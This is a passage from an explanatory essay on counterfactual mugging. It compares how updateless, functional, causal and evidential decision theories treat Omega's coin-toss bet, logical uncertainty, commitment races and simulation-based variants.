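If Alice updates on her card, she chooses the best act for each card separately and so follows the second policy. UDT picks the fourth. In the formula, what she does with a low card affects U for the high card, because it determines what Bob infers when she hides her card.

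Always hiding her card is Alice's best policy for any probability h of a high card strictly between 0 and 1, not just for an even chance. If she does this, Bob says h and she loses h² on average. Under each of the other policies she loses h on average, which is more than h².

Alice should hide her low cards only if Bob is reasonably good at guessing why she is hiding a card. Suppose that she shows low cards and hides high ones, and that Bob gives a probability b to "high" when she hides her card. If high and low cards are equally likely, her average loss is 0.5 × b² dollars, which is less than 25 cents if b is below about 0.71. If Bob says one half whenever he sees no card, she loses only 12.5 cents on average. Demski and Garrabrant describe UDT's advantage here as the ability to keep a secret.

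### How functional decision theory fits in

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), too, you should pay Omega. FDT is the view that you should choose the best output for your decision procedure, counting every place where someone runs or predicts that procedure. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) split this view into two ideas in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*.

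They begin with a standard causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects. They then attach a second node to each variable for its mechanism, which sets the probabilities of the variable's values. The mechanism behind your decision is your decision rule, or policy. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from your decision rule to the demon's way of predicting you, which explains why her prediction matches your choice even though the choice doesn't cause it.

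An updateless theory differs from an ordinary, "updateful" one in two ways. It evaluates decision rules instead of acts, and it does so without taking your observation into account. MacDermott and his co-authors stress that you have to make both changes. If you evaluate whole policies while assuming that the coin fell tails, the policy of paying is still worth −$100.

A theory must also say what your choice can influence. Evidential theories count whatever your choice is evidence about, and causal theories count its physical effects. Functional theories count its logical consequences, such as what another copy of the same program will do. FDT is updateless and uses logical consequences, so its expected utility for a decision rule is

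E[U | do(decision rule)],

where "do" means setting the rule to a given value and following the consequences, logical ones included.

A prisoner's dilemma against your own copy shows the difference between logical and physical consequences. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, you and the copy get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. You observe nothing beforehand, so refusing to update makes no difference. A causal theorist defects because her choice has no physical effect on the copy. A follower of FDT cooperates because she reasons that the two programs must give the same answer.

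Combining each of the three kinds of influence with either updating or not updating gives six theories. The first three columns of results come from MacDermott and colleagues, and the last comes from applying their formulas to Omega's request.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy | Omega's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
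| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect | Pay |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |

All three updateless theories pay Omega and all three updateful ones refuse, so what matters in counterfactual mugging is whether you update. (Updateless CDT pays only if Omega's forecast is a physical effect of your policy, as with the causal version of Meacham's rule.)

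UDT and FDT are therefore closely related. MacDermott and his co-authors find it hard to compare them precisely, because neither has a formal definition. As they understand it, Dai meant UDT to be an evidential theory in which you control an algorithm and not just one body, but they think that in practice it relies on the same notion of logical consequence as FDT. They also note that FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares presented it, chooses an act for the present observation instead of a whole policy. This is closer to Dai's 2009 version of UDT than to his 2010 correction.

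The same authors raise a difficulty for FDT that is easy to miss in Omega's game. You can learn about physical effects by assigning policies to people at random and seeing what happens. But nobody knows, even in principle, how to find out what would follow logically if a program returned something other than what it does. Updateless EDT avoids this problem because it needs only ordinary correlations between decision rules and outcomes. The authors think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in cases that philosophers consider questionable.

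### Which probabilities count as the prior?

Nesov's problem comes with a prior, because Omega says that the coin is fair, but paying is also the better policy for most other priors. If P is the prior probability of heads, paying is better whenever 10,000 × P is greater than 100 × (1 − P), that is, when P is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

The LessWrong user MBlume removed that safety margin in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009). Omega looks into an urn that holds one marble. If the marble is red, Omega may give you 1,000 units of utility. If it is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000. Suppose Omega rewards only people who would pay. If r is the prior probability of red, the policy of paying has an expected utility of 1,000r − 1,000(1 − r) = 1,000(2r − 1), so it is worth adopting only if r is above one half.

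In this version, no fair coin determines r. You have spent much of your life trying to find out the marble's colour, and your estimate has gone up and down. Other people have been running a prediction market on the same question without your knowledge, and Omega shows you a chart of its prices. Suppose your estimate was 0.7 three years ago and 0.45 last month, and the market stood at 0.55 this morning. Using these probabilities, the policy of paying is worth 400, −100 and 100 respectively. Now that Omega has told you the marble is blue, it is worth −1,000.

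Some readers gave the natural answer that you should use everything you know. That means refusing, and refusing Nesov's Omega too. Nesov replied that the question calls for an unusual sort of probability. Normally you ask how likely something is given the facts that led you to ask. Here you need to know how likely red was given only that Omega set up the arrangement, so looking into the urn after Omega has announced the colour doesn't count. He admitted that it is tricky to say what does count, and compared the problem to hindsight bias in the law, where a court deciding whether a risk was reasonable has to set aside its knowledge that an accident followed.

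Nesov's reply excludes the announcement but leaves open how to treat evidence you gathered earlier. You could use the probabilities you held just before Omega spoke. Then, if the stakes favoured paying, someone who had glimpsed the marble an hour earlier would refuse, while someone who had looked away would follow the policy of paying. People who wanted Omega's reward would therefore have a reason not to look. You could avoid this by going back to an earlier prior, but then you would throw away good evidence about how often marbles of this kind are red.

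A comment under Dai's post suggests that a computer program should do whatever its creator would have wanted, as if the creator had written a huge table listing the best output for every input. The prior would then be the creator's state of knowledge when writing the code. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. People have no such creator to consult, and nobody fixed their policies at a particular moment. If they used their state of knowledge at birth, they would never have heard of coins. They would also have to assign a prior probability to beings like No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, with little evidence to base it on.

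In Dai's formulation, the algorithm comes with a list of programs it cares about and a utility function over how they run. If your preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, you can express them as a probability for each program and a utility for each way it might run. On this reading, the prior weight on heads partly expresses how much you care about what happens if the coin lands heads. Seeing tails gives you no reason to care less about that, but it doesn't determine how much you should have cared in the first place.

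### A digit of pi

Logical counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega chooses a digit of pi that you don't know, such as the trillionth. An odd digit counts as tails and an even one as heads, with the same payments as before. The digit turns out to be odd, so Omega asks for the money.

Before you heard the result, you would have called the chances even, as with the coin. You would need some assurance that Omega didn't pick an odd digit on purpose, which it could give by asking you for a random number in advance and using that number to select the digit. At these odds, the policy of paying is again worth $4,950.

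You can describe a consistent world in which a coin fell the other way, but not one in which the trillionth digit of pi is even when it is in fact odd. Anyone who calculated for long enough would have known from the start that the digit was odd. Standard probability theory also gives every logical truth a probability of 1. If your prior follows that rule, it already gives probability 1 to the digit being odd, so paying is worth −$100 even before Omega arrives.

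An updateless agent therefore pays in this case only if its prior leaves some mathematical facts uncertain. The prior can't leave all of mathematics uncertain, because the agent needs arithmetic to work out the value of a policy. The agent may have to choose as if it didn't know the digit, even if it could calculate it in a second. Soares and Fallenstein describe something similar in the empirical case, where a policy-chooser acts as if it can't tell whether it is really making an observation or is only part of someone's prediction.

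One argument for paying is that these offers might come often and involve different digits. About half of all digits are even, so over a hundred offers a payer could expect to gain about $500,000 and pay about $5,000. An agent who always calculates the digit first and then refuses gets nothing. The argument is less persuasive if Omega makes the offer only once, since to justify paying you then have to care about a result that mathematics rules out.

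Soto (2024) generalizes from this case in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. If you expect to play Omega's game, you have a reason not to let your choices depend on the digit. But you also have reasons to learn it, because knowing more mathematics helps with many other decisions, some of which you can't foresee. Soto thinks this conflict arises for every piece of information, whether it is the trillionth digit of pi, the tenth digit or the proof of a famous theorem.

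### Updating on some things and not others

An agent can update on some kinds of information and keep its prior for the rest. Soto explored these positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing in another post of February 2024, *The lattice of partial updatelessness*. They are called a lattice because they can't all be ranked from least to most updateless. Suppose only two facts matter, a coin toss and a digit of pi. An agent that updates on both is more updateful than one that updates on neither, but an agent that updates only on the coin is neither more nor less updateful than one that updates only on the digit.

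One of Soto's readers proposed updating on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent pays Nesov's Omega because it learned the result of the toss by being told, which is an observation. In the pi version, it refuses once it has calculated the digit. The main advantage is that it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The reader accepted that the agent would lose money in a world full of logical counterfactual muggings, but doubted that such situations are common. If they were, the agent could look for an external way to commit itself, as an EDT agent might in other cases.

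Soto objected that no sharp line separates what you learn by calculating from what you learn by observing. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that our beliefs form a single web in which evidence can bear on any of them. The reader answered that you could define the line well enough in practice by starting with a prior over possible universes, leaving the prior alone when you observe something, and updating on whatever you calculate internally. This seems workable for a program with a clearly marked input channel, but it is less clear how to apply it to a person who reads the trillionth digit of pi in a book.

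Soto's second objection is that the agent would have to commit itself before doing the calculations that might spoil the commitment. At that stage it hasn't thought much about anything, so the commitment may be a bad one.

### When the prior is mistaken

Choosing a policy by the prior works well if the prior is roughly right. Soto worries mainly about what happens when it isn't, especially between agents trying to predict each other. He was responding to the view that superintelligent AIs would avoid conflict simply by being updateless.

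His example is the game of Chicken, in which each of two players can be aggressive or give way. If one is aggressive and the other gives way, the aggressive player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way they get 5 each, and if both are aggressive they lose 40 each. Before thinking hard about the other player, you believe she will give way with probability 0.95. Being aggressive is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5, and giving way is worth 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. You also worry that if you learn more about her, you will find out that she is committed to aggression and feel forced to give way. So you commit to aggression now. She has the same prior about you and does the same, so you each lose 40.

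Researchers call this a commitment race. Each player did what was best according to a prior that turned out to be wrong, and each had a reason to stop learning before she could correct that prior. A player who waited to see what the other did would have given way and got 0. She would also have been easy to exploit, since anyone who knew she was waiting could safely have been aggressive.

Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribes updatelessness, because an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It responds to what it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that the agent can learn whatever it likes, but argued that it must decide in advance which of its future acts will depend on which information. Letting an act depend on what you learn helps you respond well to circumstances, but it can also give other people a way to manipulate you. No single rule for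 when the dependence is worthwhile works for every set of beliefs, so agents with different priors will adopt different policies and may clash.

This reply seems right but incomplete. In the card game, Alice can look at her card without harm because hiding it was a sound policy whatever the probability of a high card. In Chicken, aggression is the better policy only if the other player has more than an 8/9 chance of giving way, so a player whose prior is slightly too optimistic can commit herself to a disaster.

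In a further exchange, titled *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, participants discussed whether a good enough prior would solve this by itself. Such a prior could include the possibility that it is mistaken, and so lead the agent to wait. Soto granted that this helps, but argued that any prior has to stop somewhere, long before you know enough to commit yourself to something forever. Another participant thought that overweighting one's first beliefs was an error in reasoning about evidence, and therefore not an objection to updatelessness.

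### Letting the prior change

Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT only makes sense if your earlier self could foresee every situation you might face. A real agent is smaller than the world it lives in and sometimes has to think of possibilities it had never considered. Its earlier self can't have chosen a good policy for those possibilities.

Open-minded updatelessness is an attempt to deal with this. When you think of a possibility that your prior left out, you revise the prior to include it and look for the best policy again. You still don't update on ordinary evidence. If you had never imagined a being like No-mega, hearing about him would be a reason to reconsider paying Omega, but seeing the coin land tails would not be, because your prior already allowed for tails.

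*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) tests the idea with an Omega who keeps coming back to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Ordinary UDT keeps paying forever, because choosing between always paying and always refusing is just like choosing once. After some years, many people who would pay the first time might start to feel that they were wasting money on a world that isn't real.

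If the toss is a digit of pi, a commenter under the post suggested that you might stop paying on the day you would have discovered the digit had Omega never appeared. But it is unclear what you would have discovered, since you would presumably have found an even digit in the case where it is even and an odd digit in the case where it is odd. The compromise sets a date to stop paying but doesn't explain why the other case mattered until then.

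Soto sees open-mindedness as a way of asking which partial commitments look safe given what we know now, and he doesn't think it removes the conflict between learning and commitment. One defender answered that if you know of a specific reason that keeping to the policy would do harm, the open-minded standard itself can require you to stop. Otherwise, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that such a reason exists.

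In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent will keep its present properties rather than change them, and sketch some first results for several versions of UDT. The question is difficult for CDT, because an agent that follows it would pay to become a different kind of agent before meeting Omega. It is also difficult for an agent that revises its prior, because its later self may reject the policy its earlier self chose.

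In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski defends UDT but admits that its need for a prior is "a real cost". For any suitable decision problem, some prior makes UDT's answer the best one, but the problem doesn't specify that prior, so no single version of UDT does best in all of them. CDT and EDT do well in fewer problems, but they need only the agent's present beliefs and values, plus causal information for CDT. Demski thinks the drawback is small for theoretical agents with a built-in prior and larger for agents whose basic concepts change over time. One remedy he considers, a form of open-minded updatelessness, is for the agent to carry its prior along with its current beliefs, so that both can change.

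The essay also discusses geometric UDT, which bases the choice on what you care about. You divide the possible worlds into groups, each standing for one view of what might matter to you. A policy is acceptable if no other policy would do better for one group without doing worse for another. If all worlds belong to a single group, you maximise expected utility by the prior, as in ordinary UDT. If every world has its own group, you may behave like someone who updates on everything.

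If you put heads and tails in the same group in Omega's game, paying is worth $4,950 to that group and refusing is worth nothing, so you should pay. If you put them in separate groups, paying gives $10,000 to the heads group and takes $100 from the tails group. Neither policy is better for both groups, so you may pay or refuse. Demski says he hasn't fully worked out this approach and isn't certain of its details. It would allow someone to refuse Omega because she wants her money in the real world, and the result of the coin flip is part of what determines which world is real.

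## Is it rational to pay after the coin has landed?

People who refuse to pay Omega accept that paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, but they deny that this gives you a reason to pay once you know the coin landed tails. People who pay think it does, even if you never promised or planned to pay.

### The case for keeping the $100

On tails, you know exactly what each choice will bring. Paying will leave you $100 poorer, refusing will leave you with what you have, and nothing else will be different. According to a principle that the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), when you are certain what situation you are in and what each act would give you, you should choose the act that gives you the most. Expected utility helps you choose under uncertainty, and here you have none, so you should refuse.

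You might object that nobody is ever completely certain how a coin fell. MacAskill replies that a similar principle would cover near certainty. A little doubt also wouldn't make paying worthwhile at Nesov's stakes. Suppose you think there is one chance in a thousand that Omega misread the coin and will give you the $10,000 when it notices. Paying then has an expected value of 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −$89.90.

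Payers often answer that if the coin had landed heads, a refuser would have missed out on $10,000. Chris Leong, a LessWrong contributor who reviewed the usual reasons for paying and found most of them inadequate, pointed out that a refuser can accept this and still deny that the missed prize is relevant now. He thought the appeal to precommitment had a similar gap. You would have committed yourself to paying if you had known about the arrangement, but you didn't know and didn't commit. Acting as if you had committed yourself to taking one box in Newcomb's problem usually gets you the million, but acting as if you had committed yourself to paying after the coin lands tails just loses you $100.

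Refusers can also borrow the other side's slogan that rational agents should win. Yudkowsky argued for it in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, and said that one-boxers needn't stick to a style of reasoning that leaves them poor. A refuser can say that she needn't stick to a calculation about policies either, because she is $100 better off if she doesn't pay.

Many people would pay the $100 to be safe, which is a reasonable hedge if you are unsure which view is right. Suppose you think the payers' view has a 2% chance of being correct, and you value paying at $4,950 if it is and −$100 if it isn't. Paying is then worth 0.02 × 4,950 − 0.98 × 100 = $1. But this only shows how to act while you are unsure and doesn't help you work out which view is right.

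Higher stakes make the case for refusing more vivid. Leong imagined Omega asking for your hand instead of your money. Had the coin landed heads, you would have been dying, and Omega would have saved you if you were someone who would give up the hand on tails. Many people would accept those terms before the toss. Once the coin lands tails, though, you are in no danger and would lose the hand for nothing. A defender of paying compared this to mutual aid. Suppose a friend would risk great harm to save your life, trusting you to do the same, and the friend turns out to be the one in danger. You might think you should make the sacrifice, since it could have been your life at stake. Leong replied that this won't persuade someone who doesn't care how she would have fared if things had gone differently. The sacrifice in the mutual-aid case also saves a friend, whereas giving Omega your hand saves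 no one.

### The best act and the best sort of person to be

MacAskill thinks paying is irrational but can seem rational because people who argue for it confuse the question of which act is best with the question of what sort of person it is best to be. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she plays better if she follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early, than if she thinks only about checkmate. Similarly, the standard that makes an act right may differ from the method you should use to choose your acts.

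He proposes applying expected utility to everything we might want to assess, including acts, characters and rules. He calls this global CDT when the underlying theory is CDT. It implies that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is a cooperator, because other people can often tell what you are like and treat you accordingly. He thinks we can say similar things about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. If we extend this to Omega, it is good to be someone who pays, but paying after the coin lands tails is a mistake.

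A more recent critique, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), makes the same distinction with an example. A reliable predictor blackmails you for $100 only if it foresees that you will give in. You are better off as someone who would never give in, since you won't be blackmailed. But if you are blackmailed, it is rational to pay, because losing $100 is much better than being ruined.

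Global CDT recommends being the sort of person who pays, but it also recommends refusing when Omega asks for your money, and you can't do both. MacAskill accepts this. He says that paying is an irrational act that comes from a disposition it is rational to have. He doesn't regard this as a contradiction, because one verdict is about the act and the other is about the disposition.

Whether a disposition to pay is worth acquiring also depends on when you assess it. If a causal theorist assesses it after learning that the coin fell tails, she has no reason to become someone who pays the Omega in front of her, only someone who pays any Omegas she might meet later. The distinction between acts and dispositions explains why the earlier calculation seemed to matter, but an agent who updates on the result can use it only to praise a disposition she should already have had.

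Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT partly by claiming that its followers end up with more utility. MacAskill thinks this argument confuses the same two questions, and that it doesn't favour a single theory even as an argument about dispositions. The theory you would want your daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, you would want her to follow a different theory. He adds that nobody could do the calculations for any of these theories at every moment, so the best method for a real person is a collection of rough rules.

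In response to an early draft of MacAskill's critique, Demski said that the best theory is the one with the highest expected utility according to the problem's prior. MacAskill replied with an example in which you initially expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He thought that judging by the prior would mean choosing avocado, which he considered absurd.

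Demski replied under the published version that this overlooks the fact that a policy can depend on what you learn. Suppose your prior gives a 60 per cent chance that you prefer avocado to hummus, and a sandwich is worth 1 if it is the one you prefer and 0 otherwise. Under the prior, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6, while choosing whichever you turn out to prefer has an expected value of 1. So the best policy under the prior is to choose hummus if you learn that you like it better. This answers the example well, but it doesn't settle the original dispute. A refuser can accept that following the prior makes sense for sandwiches and still ask why she should follow it when that means giving up $100.

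### Testing a procedure by putting it in the problem

In his later *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against the idea that payers and refusers are answering different questions. He begins with one way to describe a decision problem, which is to list the agent's present probabilities, utilities and available acts. He calls this a decision-point, and it is all you need if you think of decision theory as giving advice. For the person facing Omega, the decision-point already includes the knowledge that the coin fell tails.

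Demski prefers to think as a designer would, treating a decision problem as a process that takes a complete decision procedure, consults it along the way, and produces an outcome. In Omega's game, the process tosses a coin. On tails, the procedure determines whether to pay $100. On heads, the process checks what the procedure would do on tails and awards $10,000 if it would pay. Over a thousand runs, you can expect to make about $4.95 million with a procedure that pays and nothing with one that refuses.

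This test is fair only if the procedure has accurate beliefs about the problem. Demski's example of an unfair test is the Smoking Lesion, a standard case in which a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. You enjoy smoking. CDT tells you to smoke, so its followers all smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Among them, smoking is not a sign of the lesion, contrary to the problem's description. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure when the beliefs it gives the procedure match what actually happens. We can't blame a procedure for doing badly in a situation it could never be in.

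He considers two definitions of calibration, and they have different consequences for Omega's game:

- **Observation calibration.** When the process consults the procedure about an observation, it supplies the true probabilities given that observation. Omega's request always means that the coin fell tails, so a procedure that is certain of tails is calibrated. It stays calibrated even when Omega consults it hypothetically on heads.
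- **Subjective-state calibration.** The procedure's beliefs must match the facts across all the occasions on which the process consults it with those beliefs. Half of those occasions are hypothetical questions that Omega asks after heads. The procedure therefore can't be certain of tails, and has to allow that it may be inside Omega's forecast.

Under the first definition, an updating agent knows that the coin fell tails and refuses to pay. Under the second, it may have an ordinary reason to pay, because its answer could earn the $10,000. Demski favours the first because it seems to cover more problems, including those where a powerful predictor imagines you seeing something that never happens, but he says he might come to think the two are equally general. If you accept the first definition and judge procedures by their average performance, you should pay.

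A defender of updating can question the second condition. Leong described the appeal to averages as circular. The payer offers her higher average as evidence that what would have happened on heads should count, but that average already counts it. Payers reply that looking only at tails assumes that you should update, which is just as circular. Both points seem right, and if they are, average performance alone can't settle the matter.

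One defender of paying tried to break the tie by arguing that decision theory is meant to help us choose well later, and that someone thinking ahead has to allow for both heads and tails. Leong agreed that this justifies committing yourself to paying in future, as even a causal theorist would, but asked what to do about an Omega who has already tossed the coin. The defender granted that no agent starts out perfect, so one that refused a few Omegas before settling on payment wouldn't be clearly irrational. The defender concluded only that refusing forever would be worse, which is a weaker claim than that you must pay now.

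MacAskill would also question the move from designing agents to advising them. He says that what we should program into a machine will be far messier than any standard theory, and will depend on the machine's circumstances and computing power. A theory of rational choice, as he understands it, tells you which act is right.

### Should your decisions work against each other?

Demski has another objection to keeping acts and policies separate. He says that when we call something an agent, we mean that its parts and decisions serve a common purpose, as a shark's skin helps it glide through the water. So good advice to an agent shouldn't set some of its decisions against others.

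An agent that updates can end up in such a conflict over Omega's game. Before the toss, it would spend up to $4,950 to make sure it pays on tails. After the toss, it would spend up to $100 to get out of paying. If it buys a contract beforehand and later bribes someone to cancel it, it has wasted both payments.

The updater can answer that people often change their plans when they learn something, and nobody calls this a conflict. For example, you set out for the grocery store, discover that it is closed and go home. But your original plan already allowed for that discovery, because if asked beforehand what to do if the store was closed, you would have said to go home. An updating agent, asked before the toss what it should do on tails, says that it should pay. When tails comes up, it refuses, even though it has learned nothing that wasn't already in the question.

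I think this is the most awkward fact for those who refuse, but they can reply that before the toss, you value paying on tails only as a means to the prize on heads, and once you know there will be no prize, you no longer have that reason to pay. On this view, the earlier and later selves each want money in the world they actually live in, and the earlier self doesn't yet know which world that is. Demski allows for this answer in the part of his essay on geometric UDT, where an agent that cares only about the real world may refuse.

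### The symmetric version

Leong and another LessWrong contributor, cousin_it, independently found a version of the problem in which people who refuse to pay do worse however the coin lands. In this version, Omega asks you for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails. It then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. You know how the coin landed when you choose whether to pay.

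| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

Suppose you see heads. Whether you receive the $10,000 depends on what you would have done on tails, so paying seems only to cost you $100. The same reasoning applies if you see tails. Someone who refuses either way gets nothing, while someone who pays either way gets $9,900. Leong called this the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma because you and the person you would have been each do better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both pay.

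Here the payer ends up with $9,900 and the refuser with nothing, so she doesn't need to appeal to an average or to a prize in a world that isn't real. This finally convinced Leong that paying is justified, because it shows that updating fails by its own standard. He and cousin_it couldn't think of a principled way to care about the unrealised side of the coin here but not in Nesov's version.

Still, an agent can pay in the symmetric version without giving up updating. An evidential theorist who sees heads might take her paying as evidence that she would also have paid on tails. Paying is worth it if it raises the probability of this by more than one percentage point, because 1 per cent of $10,000 is $100. When a reader suggested this, another answered that the two decisions follow different observations and so needn't go together. That is true of some people, but many would expect to make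 the same choice on heads as on tails when the problem is symmetric. For them, the symmetric version counts against CDT more than against updating.

The lesson also doesn't transfer straightforwardly to Nesov's problem, where an agent who pays after seeing tails loses $100 and one who refuses loses nothing. An agent could adopt a policy whenever it would leave her better off however the coin falls, and otherwise do what is best given what she knows. She would then pay in the symmetric version and refuse in the original. This rule seems principled enough, since in the symmetric version she gets something for her money.

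You can challenge the rule by gradually turning one problem into the other. Suppose the reward on heads stays at $10,000, but the reward on tails is some smaller sum, y. A person who always pays then nets $9,900 on heads and y − 100 on tails. If y is $101, she gains $1 on tails, so under the rule she should pay. If y is $99, she loses $1 on tails, so she should refuse, although her expected gain before the toss has fallen only from $4,950.50 to $4,949.50. A payer will find it strange that a two-dollar change in y should matter so much. A refuser will answer that any purchase stops being worthwhile at the point where you start losing money on it.

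### Paying not to know

Another apparent drawback of updating is that it can make you want to avoid free information. Suppose the coin has landed under a cup, and Omega hasn't yet made its forecast. You can give your answer now, to take effect if the coin is tails, or you can look under the cup before answering.

If you answer before looking at the coin, you should agree to pay under both CDT and EDT, and your expected gain is $4,950. If you look first and see tails, you should refuse under both theories. Omega can foresee this, so you won't get the prize on heads either, and your expected gain is zero. An updating agent would therefore pay up to $4,950 to keep the cup in place until it has answered. As with Nesov's contract, only an evidential theorist would still pay for this once Omega had made its forecast.

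In most decisions, free information can't make you worse off on average, since you can always ignore it. An updating agent can't ignore how the coin fell, because its theory requires it to act on whatever it knows. A follower of UDT can look at the coin and still pay. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a serious advantage. They would recommend blindfolds and contracts if people needed them to get more utility, but they think a theory is better if its followers do just as well without them.

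Defenders of updating can say that the harm comes from Omega, who treats people differently according to what they will do once they have the information, and not from the information itself. Similarly, a negotiator may do better by switching off her phone, because the other side then knows that she can't agree to new demands. But if a call gets through anyway, it doesn't follow that she should act as if she hadn't heard it.

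This reply explains why it can be rational to avoid information, but anyone who gives it concedes that updating has a cost. Someone who needs a $4,950 blindfold is less well equipped to face Omega than someone who doesn't. How much this matters depends on whether you think a theory of rational choice should be judged by what it costs its followers before they choose. As with contracts, no blindfold is available to someone who first hears of the arrangement when Omega tells her that the coin fell tails.

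### A predictor who rewards refusal

All these arguments for paying depend on the assumption that predictors reward payers. The rival predictor No-mega instead gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. Refusing is the better policy if the probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega exceeds 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should therefore refuse, because refusing is worth $5,000 on average and paying only $2,475.

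Omega and No-mega needn't be equally likely once one of them has appeared, but a payer who sets p to zero because she has met Omega must explain why she doesn't also update on the coin. A more careful reply is to treat Omega's appearance as evidence about what predictors are generally like. Suppose you think it equally likely that nine predictors in ten are like Omega or that only one in ten is. Your probability that any given predictor is like No-mega starts at one half. After you meet Omega, the first possibility has a probability of 0.9, so the chance that the next predictor will be like No-mega is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. That is well below 0.33, so you should commit to paying in future meetings. It doesn't show that you should pay the Omega you have already met, since you reached 0.18 by updating on its arrival.

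Payers might also say that No-mega isn't fair. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best in fair problems, where your beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how you behave in the dilemma at hand. No-mega rewards you for what you would do in somebody else's game. MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares, by their own admission, can't define the class of fair problems precisely. It would also be hard to define fairness so that it excludes No-mega but not Omega, who rewards you on heads for what you would have done on tails. In Demski's framework, the outcome of a decision problem can depend on what your procedure would do in several situations, so both beings are allowed.

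The best reason to ignore No-mega is therefore that hardly anyone rewards untrustworthiness, which is also why Schwarz's reader thought Newcomb's Revenge was rare. If you believe this before you meet either being, p is small from the start and you don't need to update on Omega's arrival.

### Might you be the simulation?

Someone who updates on the coin having landed tails may not have to refuse after all, because they may not be able to tell that it did. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega predicts your choice by running a perfect simulation of you. It tells the simulated person that the coin fell tails and asks for $100. The simulated person's experience would be just like yours, so when you hear the request, you might be the real person after tails or the simulated one after heads.

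If Omega runs the simulation only on heads, these two possibilities are equally likely. Paying causes Omega to give the real you $10,000 if you are in the simulation, and costs you $100 if you are not. If you care about what the real you receives, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. A causal decision theorist who has updated on everything she has heard should therefore pay. Paying is worthwhile for her as long as her probability of being in the simulation is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

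The calculation is harder if Omega runs the simulation whichever way the coin lands. One person then hears the request on heads, and two do on tails. This is like the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't tell which awakening she is in. Philosophers known as "thirders" give each of the three possible awakenings the same probability, while "halfers" keep heads at one half and divide the other half between the two tails awakenings.

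| Where you might be | Thirder | Halfer | Effect of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, after heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | +$10,000 |
| Simulated, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | none |
| Real, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | −$100 |

A thirder values paying at $3,300 and a halfer values it at $4,975, so both pay. But they can disagree when the prize is small. If Omega offered only $60 for your $100, a policy of paying would lose you $20 on average, calculated from before the toss. A thirder refuses, since a third of $60 is less than a third of $100. A halfer pays, because half of $60 is more than a quarter of $100. In this example, only the thirder's beliefs make CDT agree with the best policy.

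Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this agreement extends. The "ex ante optimal policy" is the one with the highest expected utility before you find yourself in the problem, and "anthropics" here means reasoning about which of several similar agents you might be. Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown in 1997 that when everything that depends on your policy is an exact copy of you, a causal decision theorist with a thirder's beliefs can always accept the ex ante optimal policy.

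Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and other agents that resemble you less closely. They allow you to choose at random, so a policy assigns a probability to each act, and they describe how each other agent's behaviour depends on those probabilities. Their proof applies when you can model each agent as if it sampled your choice a fixed number of times and responded to the results. A predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time fits this description, because you can imagine it simulating you half the time and guessing at random otherwise. They prove that, with suitable beliefs about where you might be, CDT accepts a policy exactly when no slight shift towards any act would, to a first approximation, raise your ex ante expected utility. The best policy always meets this condition.

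They also have a method that doesn't involve literal simulations. It works whenever the other agents' behaviour varies smoothly with your policy, and again the ex ante optimal policies are always among those that CDT accepts. They mention, as one justification, that perhaps you should identify with anything you believe will act exactly as you do, even if it is only a prediction in someone's mind.

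The theorem doesn't guarantee that CDT will accept only the best policy. In Omega's original game, CDT accepts only the policy of always paying, because your expected winnings rise steadily with your probability of paying. But suppose Omega runs two simulations on heads and gives you the prize only if both pay. If you expect the other simulated person to refuse, your own payment can't win the prize and might cost you $100. CDT therefore accepts always refusing as well as always paying. In one of the paper's own examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, CDT accepts the worst policy as well as the best.

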